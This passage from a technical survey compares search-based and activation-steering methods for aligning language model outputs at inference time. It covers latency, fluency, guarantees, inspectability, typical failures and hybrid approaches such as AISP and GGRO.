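| Delay per response | from several times to hundreds of times ordinary generation | almost none for a fixed vector, more for methods that optimise at every token |
| Fluency | usually close to the base model's, except in guided decoding | tends to fall as the push gets stronger |
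| Long outputs | more text to generate and score | a push at every token, so more chances for damage |
| What a guarantee covers | the scorer's verdict, or a rule that a program can check | the hidden state, or a probe's reading of it |
| What a reviewer can inspect | the candidates and their scores | the vectors, strengths and probe readings |
| Typical failure | a poor response with a high score | repetition, lost accuracy or a shift in the wrong direction |

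The choice between search and steering often depends on access to the model. A customer who can use a model only through a company's interface can run best-of-N or TMPC, but can't edit hidden states unless the company offers this. An operator who has the weights can use either family, so the delay matters more to the choice. Steering also lets a model show each word as it is generated, which TMPC and AISP don't allow.

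The difference in fluency comes from how each method chooses words. In best-of-N and TMPC, the unmodified model writes every candidate, so a broken sentence is no more likely than usual, and the scorer will probably reject it. Guided decoding and steering lack this protection because they override the model's choice at each token. If steering causes a serious error at one token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, about 12 percent of 128-token responses will contain one, compared with 64 percent of 1,024-token responses. AxBench limited answers to 128 tokens, so it could easily miss this problem. Search also gets harder with length, but TMPC's translation tests covered passages of up to 1,024 tokens.

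Guarantees for steering apply to an earlier stage of generation than those for search. InferenceGuard's guarantee covers the response's scores, while LiSeCo's covers only a hidden state, from which the model still has to produce the text. An operator could also check a steered model's responses against an exact rule, such as a word limit, but would need other responses to choose from whenever one failed.

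A search record is easy to read because it is ordinary text with a score for each candidate. With 1,024 candidates per prompt, however, reviewers will read little of it. A steering vector is compact, but reviewers have to test it to find out what it changes besides the intended behavior, because they can't tell from its 4,096 numbers.

The typical failures also differ in how easily an operator would notice them. A program can detect a response that repeats one phrase to the end. Over-optimisation is much harder to detect, since the selected answer may read well. Some side effects of steering, such as a few points of lost accuracy, are just as hard to see in a single response.

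### The case for each side

An advantage of search is that it evaluates the text the user will read. It needs no new training when the preference changes, if a scorer for the new preference exists, and it can discard a bad attempt. Its advocates can also cite results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where a better score usually means a better answer.

Advocates of steering can reply that a search can only find what the model is reasonably likely to write. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of sampling methods. If the desired kind of response has a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that 1,024 samples will include one is 10 percent. Steering that raises the probability to one in 100 gives the same chance with ten samples.

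The main argument for steering is that it changes what the model tends to write, uses little compute per response, and lets the operator adjust the strength continuously. The best reply is that a prompt also changes what the model tends to write, uses almost no extra compute, and works without access to the weights. Given the SteerScope results, advocates of steering need to show cases where prompting is too weak or too unreliable, and where a stronger effect is worth the side effects.

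An operator could combine the two methods by steering the model to make good responses more likely, then using search to choose among its responses.

### Methods that combine them

AISP combines both approaches, since it searches over complete responses to decide how to steer. Kanai and colleagues found that its noise changed the model's top choice for the next token at only about 10 percent of positions in the early rounds, and that this share rose as the search continued.

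Kanai and colleagues describe Soft Reasoning, a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues that also searches over random changes to numbers inside the model. It changes only the first token's embedding, the vector that represents that token as input. It uses Bayesian optimisation instead of averaging, choosing each new trial based on the results so far. Changing a single vector leaves far fewer numbers to search over than AISP's separate push at every token, but gives less control over the rest of the response.

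*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* combines elements of output search and internal steering. Its method, GGRO, uses gradients from a reward model, much as RE-Control uses gradients from a value function. But GGRO uses them to insert a few extra tokens that nudge the text in a better direction, so the intervention is readable.

Prompting and steering also work together, as they did for RE-Control. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that models consistently followed instructions more accurately with a prompt and steering than with the prompt alone, though some models became less coherent.

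Another option is to read the hidden states without changing them. In AxBench, the simple difference-in-means vector was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but the same kind of vector was poor at steering. Given one text with the concept and one without, it ranked them correctly about 94 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for prompting a language model to judge. A direction that detects a concept is evidently not always good for steering, which is the suspected weakness of RE-Control's value function. InferenceGuard's critic takes the safer approach of only reading hidden states, which it uses to judge unfinished candidates in a search over text.

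The simplest combination would be best-of-N with a mixture of steered and unsteered responses. Suppose an operator generates five of each and the steered ones are useless for a particular prompt. The best of five ordinary responses is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten, so the expected loss is about 0.4 standard deviations. If steering works for that prompt, the scorer can pick a steered response instead. This protects against steering vectors that make responses worse, but only if the scorer gives those responses lower scores. Steered text may be unlike anything in a reward model's training data, so an operator would need to test the scorer on steered responses before relying on it.
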